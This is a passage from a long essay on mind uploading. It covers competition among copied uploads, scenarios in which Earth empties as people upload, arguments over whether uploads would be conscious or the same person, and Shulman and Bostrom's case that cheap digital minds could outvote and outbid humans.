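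But a small advantage can spread through a market much faster than the formula allows. A commenter on Hanson's blog noted that if someone found a way to run one upload with 10% less computing power, copies of it could take over an entire industry. Shulman expects researchers to look for such improvements by altering thousands of copies and deleting the failures. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. Some of those might also risk insanity or changed values, and groups that refused them could fall below subsistence.

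### Could play and art survive as signals?

Disequilibrium does not explain why people dance and tell jokes, since our Stone Age ancestors also did many apparently useless things. A common explanation is that displays like these are hard to fake. Only a fit peacock can grow a magnificent tail, so a peahen that prefers such tails gets a fit mate. If humour and music are similar signals of a quick mind, uploads might keep them, and perhaps even consciousness, as signals to others. Bostrom admits this is hard to rule out but gives three reasons not to rely on it.

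Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that costly displays would preserve what we value among uploads. The first is that many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they reproduce by copying. The second is that uploads might have less wasteful ways to prove their abilities. Bankers already rely on account statements more than on a borrower's expensive watch, and Bostrom thinks auditors might someday inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. The third is that the displays that survived might not be worth having. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest used to compete by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth.

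Auditors could assess an upload without understanding how its mind works. They could run a thousand copies through a trial week and publish the results, from which an employer would probably learn more than from witty conversation. Such tests would be useful because the attraction of uploading is that it can copy a brain nobody understands. Assadi similarly warns that advanced AI systems may be about as opaque to themselves as our brains are to us.

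### Are human-like minds the efficient kind?

The outsourcing scenario requires modules from different minds to work well together, and Bostrom concedes that they might not. Perhaps a mathematics module has to fit a particular language module, and both have to fit the executive module. The most efficient unit would then be something like a whole human mind, and the lawyer would keep her faculties because rented modules would not work with the rest of her mind.

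But he sees no compelling reason to expect this. Human minds may be the best design only for biological brains, which cannot copy individual parts of themselves or exchange large amounts of data with other brains. Software has neither limit, so its best design may be very different.

Hanson was more optimistic, at least about the early years. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he replied that the parts of the human mind evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice problems that a focused one would miss, and love and sex help people form useful relationships. He also doubted that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a full-time job, would get much more done if he took drugs to suppress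 his sexuality and keep his mind from wandering.

This is a good answer to Alexander's prediction that employers would suppress sexual desire "about ten minutes" after uploads arrived. It is less convincing about later uploads, because Hanson's evidence comes from human brains that nobody knows how to redesign. He said he was offering no long-term assurances. By 2014, Bostrom thought competition could easily make digital minds less and less like brains, even if the first ones were conscious emulations. Pleasure and pain might also disappear if some other way of motivating a mind worked better.

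### Copies without errors

Exact copies give selection little to work on, which is a difficulty for Bostrom's scenarios as well as Hanson's. Yudkowsky explains it with Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the average of a trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait).

The covariance is large when individuals differ a lot in the trait and those with more of it leave more copies. If all uploads are identical, the covariance is zero, and the trait's average stays the same however fast they multiply. In the example above, the faster type gains only about one hundred-millionth of the population in the first round, when almost everyone belongs to the other type. When the two types are about equally common, it gains about a quarter of a percentage point per round.

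Yudkowsky mentions a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of self-copying machines so that changing a single digit would scramble the whole message. An error would then produce a broken machine instead of a slightly different one. Bostrom agrees that uploads could prevent copying errors by checking each copy before running it, but he thinks differences would arise anyway. Uploads would learn, add new abilities and exchange modules, and nobody could fully predict the effects. To prevent such differences, a society would have to ban experiments and enhancements, and Bostrom finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

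Selection could also start among the kinds of people who already exist. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would gladly give up leisure if it meant more copies of themselves. This makes the drudgery scenario easier to reach than the mindless one, because many workaholics are already available to copy. Presumably nobody alive today lacks consciousness, so somebody would have to build the mindless outsourcers step by step.

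*Technology will destroy human nature* (Kaj Sotala, 2012) recounts a 1967 experiment that shows how much selection can remove. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to replicate, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. Shorter strands replicated faster, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk by 95%, from 4,500 units to 220. Uploads would probably lose much less, because they would have to earn money for their hardware, whereas the RNA only had to replicate.

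People would also do much of the selecting on purpose. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that AI may evolve more like domesticated animals than wild ones. Companies can select AI systems for obedience, as breeders can select animals for docility, so competition need not produce selfish and domineering systems. Boudry and Friederich would worry much more about systems that reproduced without human supervision.

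Their argument makes a violent takeover seem less likely, but it does little to rule out drudgery, since an employer choosing which upload to copy might well want a docile worker who never asks for a day off. Breeding can also work quickly. *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, a January 2004 mailing-list message, notes that people have produced astounding changes in animals within about six to twelve generations.

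### Working now to play later

Some uploads might work nonstop only until they had secured their future. Assadi describes how groups with uncompetitive values could compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe from rivals, then turn to what they cared about. Selection would not eliminate them in the meantime, because they would behave just like minds that cared only about work. The plan depends on defence eventually becoming much easier than attack, and on the groups still remembering what they wanted by then.

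Uploads who valued play could also pay to keep playful minds in existence, but Bostrom thinks they would probably pay too little. Even if a million people all wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would know that their own contribution made almost no difference and would spend the money on something else, so the playful minds would die out.

### Is uploading to blame?

The blogger Peter McCluskey has replied that these worries apply to almost any future in which broadly human agents compete, with or without uploading. Biological evolution could produce the same results more slowly. He therefore thinks the worries are a weak reason to oppose uploading in particular.

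The history of farming supports him to some extent. As Assadi recounts, farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. But early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, so most people would probably have rejected this change if they could.

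McCluskey is right that competition is the underlying problem, but uploading could make it much more urgent. With a 1% advantage per round, the takeover in the table takes 35,000 years if each round lasts a human generation, and less than four years if each round lasts a day. The faster takeover would leave a society much less time to try remedies. McCluskey, however, expects most changes to existing uploads to bring only small gains in efficiency, which would leave the fastest-thinking uploads plenty of time to respond.

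He is also not very worried about endless work, because he thinks people could design minds to enjoy it and a capacity for fun would probably take very few extra resources. The table shows that if this capacity slowed copying by even 0.1%, minds without it could go from one in a million to half the population in 38 years of daily rounds. McCluskey accepts that tiny disadvantages can add up like this, but he is fairly optimistic that the world could agree to protect something that takes so few resources.

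Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think that uncontrolled evolution would lead to either of his scenarios, or that it wouldn't. If it would, he believes only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent them.

Assadi adds that very strong cooperation between separate powers, or defences so good that a group could ignore its rivals, might also prevent competition from deciding the future. He gives no probabilities. But suppose there is a 50% chance of no world government, a 50% chance of no strong cooperation if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no such defences if the other two are missing. The chance that all three are missing is then one in eight. If Assadi is right that at least one of them is necessary to stop competition from deciding the future, there is at least a one in eight chance of a future that almost nobody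 would have chosen, provided that humanity doesn't go extinct first. The chance of a mindless or joyless future would be lower, since a future that nobody chose could still turn out well.

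## If everyone uploads: an emptied Earth and the question of who survives

Even if nobody outcompeted biological humans, they could also disappear if enough people chose to upload. Uploads might live in virtual worlds without illness or old age, and each person who joined them would leave one fewer human on Earth. Nearly everyone would have to leave before the planet was empty, which is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to say whether the people who left would still exist.

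### A dangerous Earth and a comfortable one

Saad describes a scenario in which the biological population falls to zero. Cheap machines for making biological molecules become common in the 2110s. People first use them for personalised medicine, but the machines also allow billions of people to create new diseases. For a few decades, governments contain the danger with regulation, surveillance, policing and enormous spending on drugs. Then new pathogens appear faster than governments can respond, and nobody can safely go outside without cumbersome protective gear. A new uploading procedure offers people an enhanced mind and a virtual body of their choice, often among friends and relatives who have already uploaded. The uploads occasionally return to the outside world in robot bodies to maintain the computers they live in.

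Everyone in this story chooses to upload, but mainly because life outside has become so unpleasant. Saad's other scenario has no such pressure. By 2060, robots do most of the work, fusion power is abundant, and average citizens of the countries that benefit live better than today's billionaires. They spend much of their money on virtual reality, and as the spending improves it, they spend more. Many people end up living mostly in virtual settings, but they keep their bodies, and Saad doesn't suggest that they die out.

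### Pleasure instead of children

In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) suspects that most intelligent species go extinct gradually, as they devote more time to pleasure and less to having and raising children. He wanted to explain why we have found no aliens, when a single expanding species could colonise the galaxy in a few million years. He argues that evolved minds pursue things that used to go with reproductive success, such as tasty food and attractive mates, rather than reproductive success itself. Technology is very good at supplying these cues without the results. For example, a soft drink costs less than fresh juice, and watching *Friends* takes less effort than keeping up real friendships. Miller calls the lure of such substitutes the "Great Temptation".

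The Earth could empty without uploading or any single event that people would recognise as a catastrophe. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and the population would fall from 8 billion to one person in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

Miller's evidence is thin. He mentions that people read more novels and had fewer children after the invention of the printing press, and that electronics companies received most of the patents in 2005. But people also have fewer children because of contraception and because more children survive, so it is hard to know how much of the decline, if any, is due to entertainment.

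Miller also doubted that everyone would succumb. Some people are more resistant than others, partly for genetic reasons, and the more resistant would leave more descendants. Over time, the survivors would come to loathe virtual entertainment and contraception. He thought this was already happening among religious fundamentalists and anti-consumerist activists, and predicted that "those practical-minded breeders will inherit the earth".

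### Smart's inner space

The futurist John Smart expects far fewer exceptions. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposed that all sufficiently advanced civilisations turn away from the stars and move into "inner space". They would live and think in ever smaller, denser and more efficient systems, and finally in something like a black hole, which he thinks might be an ideal computer. He compares this to biological development, in which identical twins differ in many details but go through the same stages of growth in the same order. In his view, a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a developmental failure, which is very rare in the late stages of an organism's growth.

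An embryo develops reliably because it inherits instructions that natural selection has tested on countless ancestors, but a civilisation has no such ancestors, which weakens the comparison. Smart answers that the universe may be one of a long line of reproducing universes, and that selection among them may have shaped how intelligence develops. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) expects people increasingly to choose to merge with machines more ethical than themselves, and concedes that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". One reader replied that people might just as well stay separate from their robots.

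The hypothesis predicts that every civilisation's stray radio and television signals should stop as it makes the transition. But silence would be weak support for the hypothesis. In Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale*, the astronomer Avi Loeb points out that humans are already becoming harder to detect because cables and optical fibres are replacing broadcasts. Loeb also imagines civilisations that retreat into an "artificial heaven" and look lifeless from outside, although even they would have to dump their waste somewhere.

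Smart and Miller both use withdrawal to explain a silent galaxy, which works only if withdrawal happens almost everywhere. If a minority in one civilisation stayed outside and kept expanding, its descendants could fill the galaxy. Similarly, if a minority on a single planet refused to upload, its descendants could repopulate that planet.

### How many people would have to leave?

Suppose that births and deaths balance among the people still on Earth, and that 5% of them upload each year. After *t* years, the number left is

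N = 8,000,000,000 × 0.95^t.

That gives 47 million people after one century, 280,000 after two and about 1,700 after three. The last person leaves after about 445 years, which is close to the few centuries Saad imagines. (If people stopped having children altogether, old age would empty the Earth in little more than a century, whether or not anyone uploaded.)

But the formula treats everyone as equally willing to upload. In reality the keenest would leave first, and those who remained would be increasingly reluctant. Suppose that 1% of people refuse to upload, that their children refuse too, and that their numbers grow by 2% a year, about as fast as the world's population grew in the late 1960s. The other 99% leave at 5% a year, as before. The total population reaches a low of about 520 million after 78 years, when more than 70% of the people left are refusers. After about 233 years, Earth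 has 8 billion people again, nearly all descended from the original 1%.

| Share who refuse | Number of people | Years to reach 8 billion at 2% growth | Years at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 116 | 231 |
| 1% | 80 million | 233 | 463 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 465 | 926 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 698 | 1,388 |

The last row is optimistic, since 8,000 people scattered around the world might never find each other, let alone keep a hospital running. Still, a few hundred thousand determined people could probably repopulate the Earth in less time than has passed since the Middle Ages.

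The calculation's weak point is its assumption that refusers' children also refuse. At 2% annual growth, each 25-year generation is 64% larger than the last, so a community could lose 39% of every generation to uploading without shrinking. If it lost half, it would shrink by 18% a generation, and a community of 80 million would take more than 2,000 years to disappear.

The age at which people upload also matters. If someone raises two children and then uploads at eighty instead of dying, uploading has no effect on the biological population. Uploading empties the Earth only if people do it before having the children they would otherwise have had.

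Attitudes to uploading are far from unanimous today, even among people who might be expected to like the idea. Cryosphere Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, a survey about freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, asked respondents about a version of themselves 200 years from now, after a procedure that scanned and destroyed their brain. Of those who answered, 43% said they cared as much about that future self as about themselves today. The analyst found this figure bafflingly high, but a majority still cared less.

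*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people's beliefs about the afterlife and their sense of meaning in life help predict whether they approve of uploading. Parents often pass such beliefs on to their children, which makes it more likely that a minority will keep refusing to upload. The study measured approval with a story in which tiny robots replace a scientist's neurons one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. The story assumes that he survives, so some people who approved of his upload might still refuse to go first.

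Voluntary uploading could therefore empty the Earth only if almost everyone agreed to leave, and people kept agreeing for centuries, or if something made staying much worse. Saad's engineered diseases would make staying worse, and so would uploads that bid up the price of farmland until the remaining humans could not afford to eat. Without such pressure, staying might even become more attractive as others left, because each remaining person would have more land and housing.

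### Would an upload be conscious?

Whether people should worry about mass uploading depends on what happens to those who upload. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from the question of whether it would be the same person as the original.

On the first, Chalmers describes two camps. Biological theorists think consciousness depends on living tissue, so no computer can have it. Functionalists think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he sees no difference between the two that would explain why only neurons could.

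In his main argument, he imagines surgeons replacing the contract lawyer's neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron would have, so her behaviour never changes. When she has no neurons left, she still drafts contracts, complains about her clients and says that she is conscious. Her experience must have vanished suddenly, faded gradually or stayed the same.

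If it vanished suddenly, one replacement must have ended it. The surgeons could divide that step into ten smaller ones, one of which must have ended it, and then divide that one again. Eventually, replacing a single neuron or less would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which is very hard to believe.

If her experience faded, halfway through she might see only in black and white while describing a red dress perfectly and believing that nothing had changed. She would be thinking clearly yet be completely wrong about her own mind. Such mistakes are possible, since some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind. But those patients' brains are not working properly, whereas the lawyer's brain is assumed to work as well as ever. Chalmers concludes that her experience most likely stays the same, and that a full upload would be conscious too.

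This argument shows that the alternatives are strange, which is a reason to doubt them but does not rule them out. It also depends on a perfect copy, because Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce what every neuron does and anything else in the brain that matters. The existing fly models leave out hormones and learning, so the argument does not support an upload made like them.

### Would it be the same person?

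Even a conscious upload might be a different person from the original. If you had a twin who was identical to you in every molecule, you would not survive your death just because your twin was still alive. Chalmers gives one argument that an upload would be a different person in the same way, and another that it would be you.

In the first, a scanner copies a man called Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is still Dave and keeps his house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the original brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave.

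In the second, doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month for 100 months. It would be odd to say that he died in month 37, or in any other month. If he is the same person after each step as before it, he is the same person at the end. The doctors could then shorten the procedure to hours, minutes or seconds, until it was almost the same as scanning and replacing the brain all at once. So Dave should survive that too.

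The two arguments can't both be right, and each has a respectable reply. Optimists can treat the first case as a split, in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, though it is then unclear which of them owns his house. Or they can say that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. But then whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to somebody else's body. Pessimists can answer the second argument by saying that a person survives only by going through the intermediate stages. A ship is still the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but a replica built from scratch is not.

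Chalmers is inclined to be optimistic, but says he would hesitate before letting anyone scan and destroy his brain. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, and would happily go through it himself. But the methods engineers are developing start by slicing up a dead brain, and nobody has a way to replace living neurons one by one. If people upload in large numbers with methods like today's, they will be using the kind of uploading he is unsure about.

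Philosophers as a group are more pessimistic than he is. In the 2009 teleporter survey that Shulman cites, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Chalmers reports that the answers depended heavily on theories of identity. Among those who think identity depends on psychological continuity, 67% chose survival, compared with only 12% of those who think it depends on biology. Asked about uploading itself in 2020, 54% of philosophers leaned towards death and just over a quarter towards survival. These opinions don't settle whether people would survive uploading, but they make it hard to call someone unreasonable for refusing to upload.

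### The case that nobody arrives

In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) go further than most pessimists and call uploading incoherent. They defend what they call biological idealism, the view that experience is the basic stuff of reality and matter is how experience looks from outside. On this view, a separate conscious subject exists only where something keeps itself apart from its surroundings, as a whirlpool does in an ocean. They think only a system that constantly builds and repairs itself can do this, and that metabolism is how this activity looks from outside. A machine that produced its own parts from raw materials might qualify in principle, but an upload would not, because it would be a program running on hardware somebody else had made.

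They add the philosopher John Searle's argument that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. A simulated kidney doesn't filter anyone's blood, and a simulated storm doesn't get the computer wet. Chalmers agrees about storms, but replies that some properties do carry over. A simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends on how a thing is organised. The disagreement is therefore about whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing, which the kidney example doesn't help to decide.

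Bekkers and Ciaunica accept the possibility that Chalmers finds implausible. They predict that as chips replaced the lawyer's neurons, her thoughts would come to feel mechanical and foreign, and that her experience would then end completely, while her behaviour stayed perfect. As partial evidence, they point to artificial limbs. More than 90% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user described wearing a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an artificial arm does not send the brain the signals a real arm would, so functionalists would also expect it to feel foreign. And unlike the prosthesis user, the lawyer could not tell researchers about the feeling, because her behaviour would not change.

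This creates a problem for Bekkers and Ciaunica's claim that the theory is testable. They write that if a person's behaviour and reports about herself were unchanged after chips replaced all her neurons, this would be evidence against them. But reports are a kind of behaviour. If the chips reproduce everything the neurons did, her reports will be unchanged whether or not she feels anything, so Bekkers and Ciaunica predict the same result that they say would be evidence against them.

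People who reject idealism can still doubt that uploads would be conscious. Bekkers and Ciaunica cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also ties consciousness to the precarious process of staying alive. This view is harder to dismiss than idealism because it is compatible with a fundamentally physical world. It requires only that metabolism matter for experience in a way that functionalists have overlooked.

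### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think it would probably work. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument for betting that God exists. He contrasts his view with that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to replace their brains with far better machines.

| | Uploads are conscious | Uploads are not conscious |
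|---|---|---|
| Refuse | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| Upload, destroying your brain | You live, with enormous enhancements | You are dead, and a machine has replaced you |

Agar suggests that even somebody who is 80% sure that Kurzweil is right should refuse. Let S be the value of the life you would have if you stayed biological and U the value of an uploaded life, with death counting as zero. If *p* is the chance that uploading kills you, uploading is the better bet only if

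(1 − p) × U > S.

With *p* at 20%, an uploaded life has to be at least 25% better than a biological one. Agar gives two reasons to doubt that it would be. He expects medicine to give people very long and healthy lives before anyone can upload, so they would have a lot to lose. He also thinks the extra benefits of uploading would mean less to us than their size suggests. A one in ten chance of $1 million and a one in a thousand chance of $100 million are both worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first because $1 million buys most of what they want. Uploading might even make things worse, since a vastly more intelligent being might no longer care about its children.

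These are good reasons for caution, but they don't support Agar's claim that everyone who uploads is irrational. Suppose someone expects to live for 1,000 years in her body or 10,000 as an upload, with a 20% chance that she won't survive uploading. Refusing makes sense only if she values the extra 9,000 years at less than a quarter of the first 1,000. Some people would value them that little, but it's also reasonable to value them more.

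Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objects that the rule "avoid anything that might kill you" is useless because too many ordinary actions might. According to a commentary published by IEET, a technology ethics institute, a tiny chance can decide Pascal's wager only because heaven is supposed to be infinitely good. When the stakes are finite, the size of the chance matters. Agar accepts this in his article, so he offers the figure of 20%. Levy thinks the risk is probably lower than Agar supposes.

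Agar suspected that many philosophers of mind would reject Searle's argument. The argument rests on a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. But in a 2020 survey, two thirds of the philosophers who gave an opinion said there was no understanding of Chinese in the story. This makes a 20% chance look less far-fetched, though the same philosophers might still think a working copy of a brain would be conscious, since it is very different from a man with a book.

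Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill. It would make sense for someone with one year left to live to upload even if the procedure had an 80% chance of killing them, as long as success meant more than five years of equally good life. If only the terminally ill uploaded, the biological population would hardly change, because fewer than 1% of people die each year and most of them have already had any children they will have.

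The wager looks worse for humanity as a whole than for one person. If surgery killed 20% of patients and 8 billion people had it, about 1.6 billion would die and the rest would be fine. But whether computers can be conscious presumably has the same answer for everybody. If there is a 20% chance that they can't, then there is a 20% chance that all 8 billion people will be gone if everyone uploads. Somebody who would accept this risk for herself might still think it reckless for everyone to take it together.

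### A mistake nobody would notice

When a new drug is dangerous, patients fall ill and doctors stop prescribing it. Uploading might give no such warning, even if it killed everyone who tried it. If uploads were not conscious but behaved exactly as the originals would have, a lawyer's upload could phone her mother and say, just as a conscious upload would, that the procedure was painless, her new surroundings are lovely and her mother should upload too.

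Suppose the mother was 88% confident beforehand that uploads would be conscious, the median figure in Caviola and Saad's survey for brain simulations in general. The call is equally likely either way, so by Bayes' rule her confidence afterwards should be

0.88 × 1 / (0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 1) = 0.88.

A billion calls would leave it at 88%. They might show that the engineers had copied behaviour accurately, but not that the uploads were conscious.

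If someone doubted that the upload was conscious, Agar says, it would perform the machine equivalent of introspection and then insist, with every sign of sincerity, that it was. It would not be lying, at least not in the usual way. Agar compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease. People with Alzheimer's usually realise that they are losing abilities when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone whose implants took over each lost ability would have no such failures, so she would have no way to notice that her mind was shrinking.

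Some errors would show in an upload's behaviour. If consciousness does something in the brain that the modellers have left out, an early upload might behave oddly, perhaps by failing to understand what people mean by pain. This would be valuable evidence that the model was incomplete. But engineers would probably treat it as a fault and adjust the model until the upload talked normally, much as fly modellers adjust unknown values until the behaviour looks right. That could correct the behaviour without restoring whatever was missing.

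Speeding up an uploaded mind could also remove its consciousness. Agar notes that the brain's unconscious processes, such as those that keep us balanced, are much faster than conscious thought, and wonders whether thought that is fast enough can be conscious. Functionalists have little reason to worry about this, because speeding up every part of a mind equally leaves its organisation unchanged. If Agar's worry is justified, though, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed might not be conscious, even though its words would sound normal when played back slowly.

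Chalmers predicts that seeing friends and relatives behave normally after partial uploading would convince most people that they were still conscious. He thinks the claim that they had become zombies, in the philosophers' sense of beings that act conscious but feel nothing, would come to seem as offensive as the same claim about people of another race. He is probably right, which makes near-unanimity easier to imagine than today's surveys suggest. But normal behavior would convince people whether or not their friends and relatives were still conscious. As doubters died or gave in, fewer people would be left to question the belief.

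If uploads were not conscious, the virtual worlds in Saad's first scenario would be Bostrom's uninhabited society, however busy they looked.

Saad thinks a galaxy full of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as extinction, and suggests hedging by building both digital and biological paradises. This would use a lot of resources inefficiently. If uploads turned out to be conscious, the resources used for biological people could have supported many more digital ones, and if they weren't, all the resources used for the digital paradise would be wasted. On Earth, however, people who refused to upload would provide a small version of this hedge using few resources, as long as the uploads left them enough land to live on.

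## Digital minds with stronger moral claims, and the case for replacing humanity

Digital minds might be able to outbid humans for farmland, and if they were conscious, they might also have a good moral claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom examine this claim in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, and worry that decent people following respectable principles could give away so much that humanity couldn't live on the rest.

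In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. Utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might one day build such beings. They use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than any human.

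### More life from the same energy

A digital mind could be a super-beneficiary simply because it needs little energy to run. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Anyone short of energy would have to choose between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life.

In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, written for Arb Research, David Mathers objects that the paper gives little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper than humans at all. But the example fits very good computers quite well. The average person uses about 2,400 watts, counting heating, transport and industry, and a 120th of that is 20 watts, roughly what a brain runs on. Schons's estimate, however, implies that an emulated brain on today's computers would use 20 megawatts, as much as about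 8,000 people.

Digital minds could also run faster. If Hanson is right about hardware costs, this doesn't produce more experience per dollar, but it gives all the extra years to one person instead of dividing them among many slower minds. An uploaded person could perhaps buy a thousand extra years of subjective life in under a year, which even a rich human cannot do. This matters to people who want to benefit those who already exist and see no value in adding new people.

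Digital minds might also enjoy themselves more. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave us stronger pains than pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. An engineer could design pleasures as intense as the worst pains and leave out the boredom that spoils them. If well-being consists in getting what you want, this is even easier, because a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist would be satisfied for billions of years.

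Mathers doubts some of these claims. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, and that would be a poor life if a good life needs a balance of things such as friendship and knowledge. He also suspects that all minds have the same maximum intensity of pleasure. A commenter replied that one could copy a human brain and alter the copy step by step, so that each change made the same experience stronger. This might show that the altered copy feels more than the original, but not how much more.

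The argument from cheap running costs avoids these problems, because it works even if a digital mind's month is no better than a human's.

Uploads might not be the best super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds produced the most well-being per unit of resources. Much of the human cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. A designer could save resources by leaving out this visual processing, but a faithful upload would have to include it.

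### Many claims or strong claims

Shulman and Bostrom also list rapid copying as a way for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries. Mathers objects that this confuses a large number of claims with a strong claim. Suppose there are a trillion digital minds, each needing as many resources to stay alive as a human and no happier. Together they have far more well-being than humanity does, but none of them turns resources into well-being any better than a human does. If a hospital could save either one human or one digital patient at the same cost, the existence of the trillion others would be no reason to choose the digital one.

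Mathers is right, though he acknowledges that the passage may just be misplaced in the paper. The mistake does little to weaken the paper's political argument, because elections and welfare budgets depend on the number of claimants.

### One mind, one vote

Many people reject utilitarianism and think nobody has a duty to give everything they own to whoever would enjoy it most. They may also think a government has no right to take it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that these people still face a problem if they believe in equal votes, welfare payments without discrimination and the freedom to have children. Each of these seems reasonable for humans, but together they could ruin humans who live alongside minds that copy themselves.

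Suppose a world government has $240 trillion a year to spend on a basic income. With 8 billion humans and no digital minds, everyone gets $30,000. Now suppose digital minds multiply, and each one gets a vote and an equal payment.

| Digital minds | Humans' share of the vote | Yearly payment to each human or digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $30,000 |
| 8 billion | 50% | $15,000 |
| 72 billion | 10% | $3,000 |
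| 792 billion | 1% | $300 |
| 8 trillion | 0.1% | $30 |

Going from the second row to the last takes only ten doublings. If a digital mind needs $100 a year for electricity, it could live comfortably on $300 a year, while a human with the same income would have to live on 82 cents a day. After those doublings, digital minds could also win any vote on taxes or property.

Unequal payments would not necessarily help. A government trying to buy as much life as possible would spend $100 to support a digital mind for a year rather than a human for a little over a day.

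Mathers suggests paying according to need. Many countries give disabled people extra benefits, and few people consider this unfair, so a government could give humans more because they cost more to keep alive. This is sensible, but it only delays the problem. If every human gets $10,000 and every digital mind $100, the humans cost $80 trillion and the remaining $160 trillion supports 1.6 trillion digital minds, which is one doubling beyond the fourth row. Unless the budget grows as fast as the population, someone has to limit copying or refuse to pay for some of the copies.

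Votes may be easier to deal with. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any rule for digital minds by asking whether we would accept it for humans in the same position. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, we would probably not let a candidate win by making the most duplicates. One solution would be for the original to share her vote with her copies, so that an uploaded lawyer and her 999 copies would each have a thousandth of a vote. This prevents people from gaining votes by copying themselves, but it also gives a thousand adults, who may soon disagree with one another, as much say as one human.

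Humans could instead claim special treatment as humans. States already do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners, usually on the grounds that people owe more to members of their own community. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds who worked as our assistants and administrators might belong to our communities more than strangers on the other side of the world. They also warn that people have used similar arguments to defend racial supremacy. It might be fair to treat a mind differently because it is very alien, but an upload would be much like us.

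### Giving humans a ten-thousandth

In the second half of the paper, Shulman and Bostrom look for a division of resources that would satisfy both sides. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that humans might find it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

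If the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be 100 times everything the world produces today. Humans could be very comfortable on that. The 90% is harder to justify, and Mathers complains that they don't explain it. He assumes they are relying on extra money mattering less to people who are already rich, but the result depends heavily on how much less. Suppose every tenfold increase in income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Humans with 0.01% would get two of these increases, and humans with everything would get six, so 0.01% would give humans only a third of the possible gain. For that share to rise to 90%, well-being would have to level off much faster. Mathers notes that Bostrom himself once suggested that rich future humans might find new and expensive ways to live extremely well.

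The bargain can be attractive even without the 90%. The alternative might be a coin toss in which humans either get everything or die out. Under the same assumption about income, humans should prefer the split as long as they would rather lose 99% of their present income than die. The utilitarian should prefer it too, since the coin toss has a 50% chance of leaving super-beneficiaries with nothing.

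The agreement would be hard to maintain once one side became far more numerous and powerful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect humans. They compare this to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

Designing minds to agree with us sounds uncomfortably like genetically engineering obedient children. They reply that a child has a natural starting point that parents could leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. They add that a well-designed mind need not have suppressed desires that conflict with its respect for humans. This may make the arrangement permissible. But an engineer who can make minds content with 99.99% could presumably make them content with nothing, so the minds' consent would be poor evidence that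 the arrangement was fair.

### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

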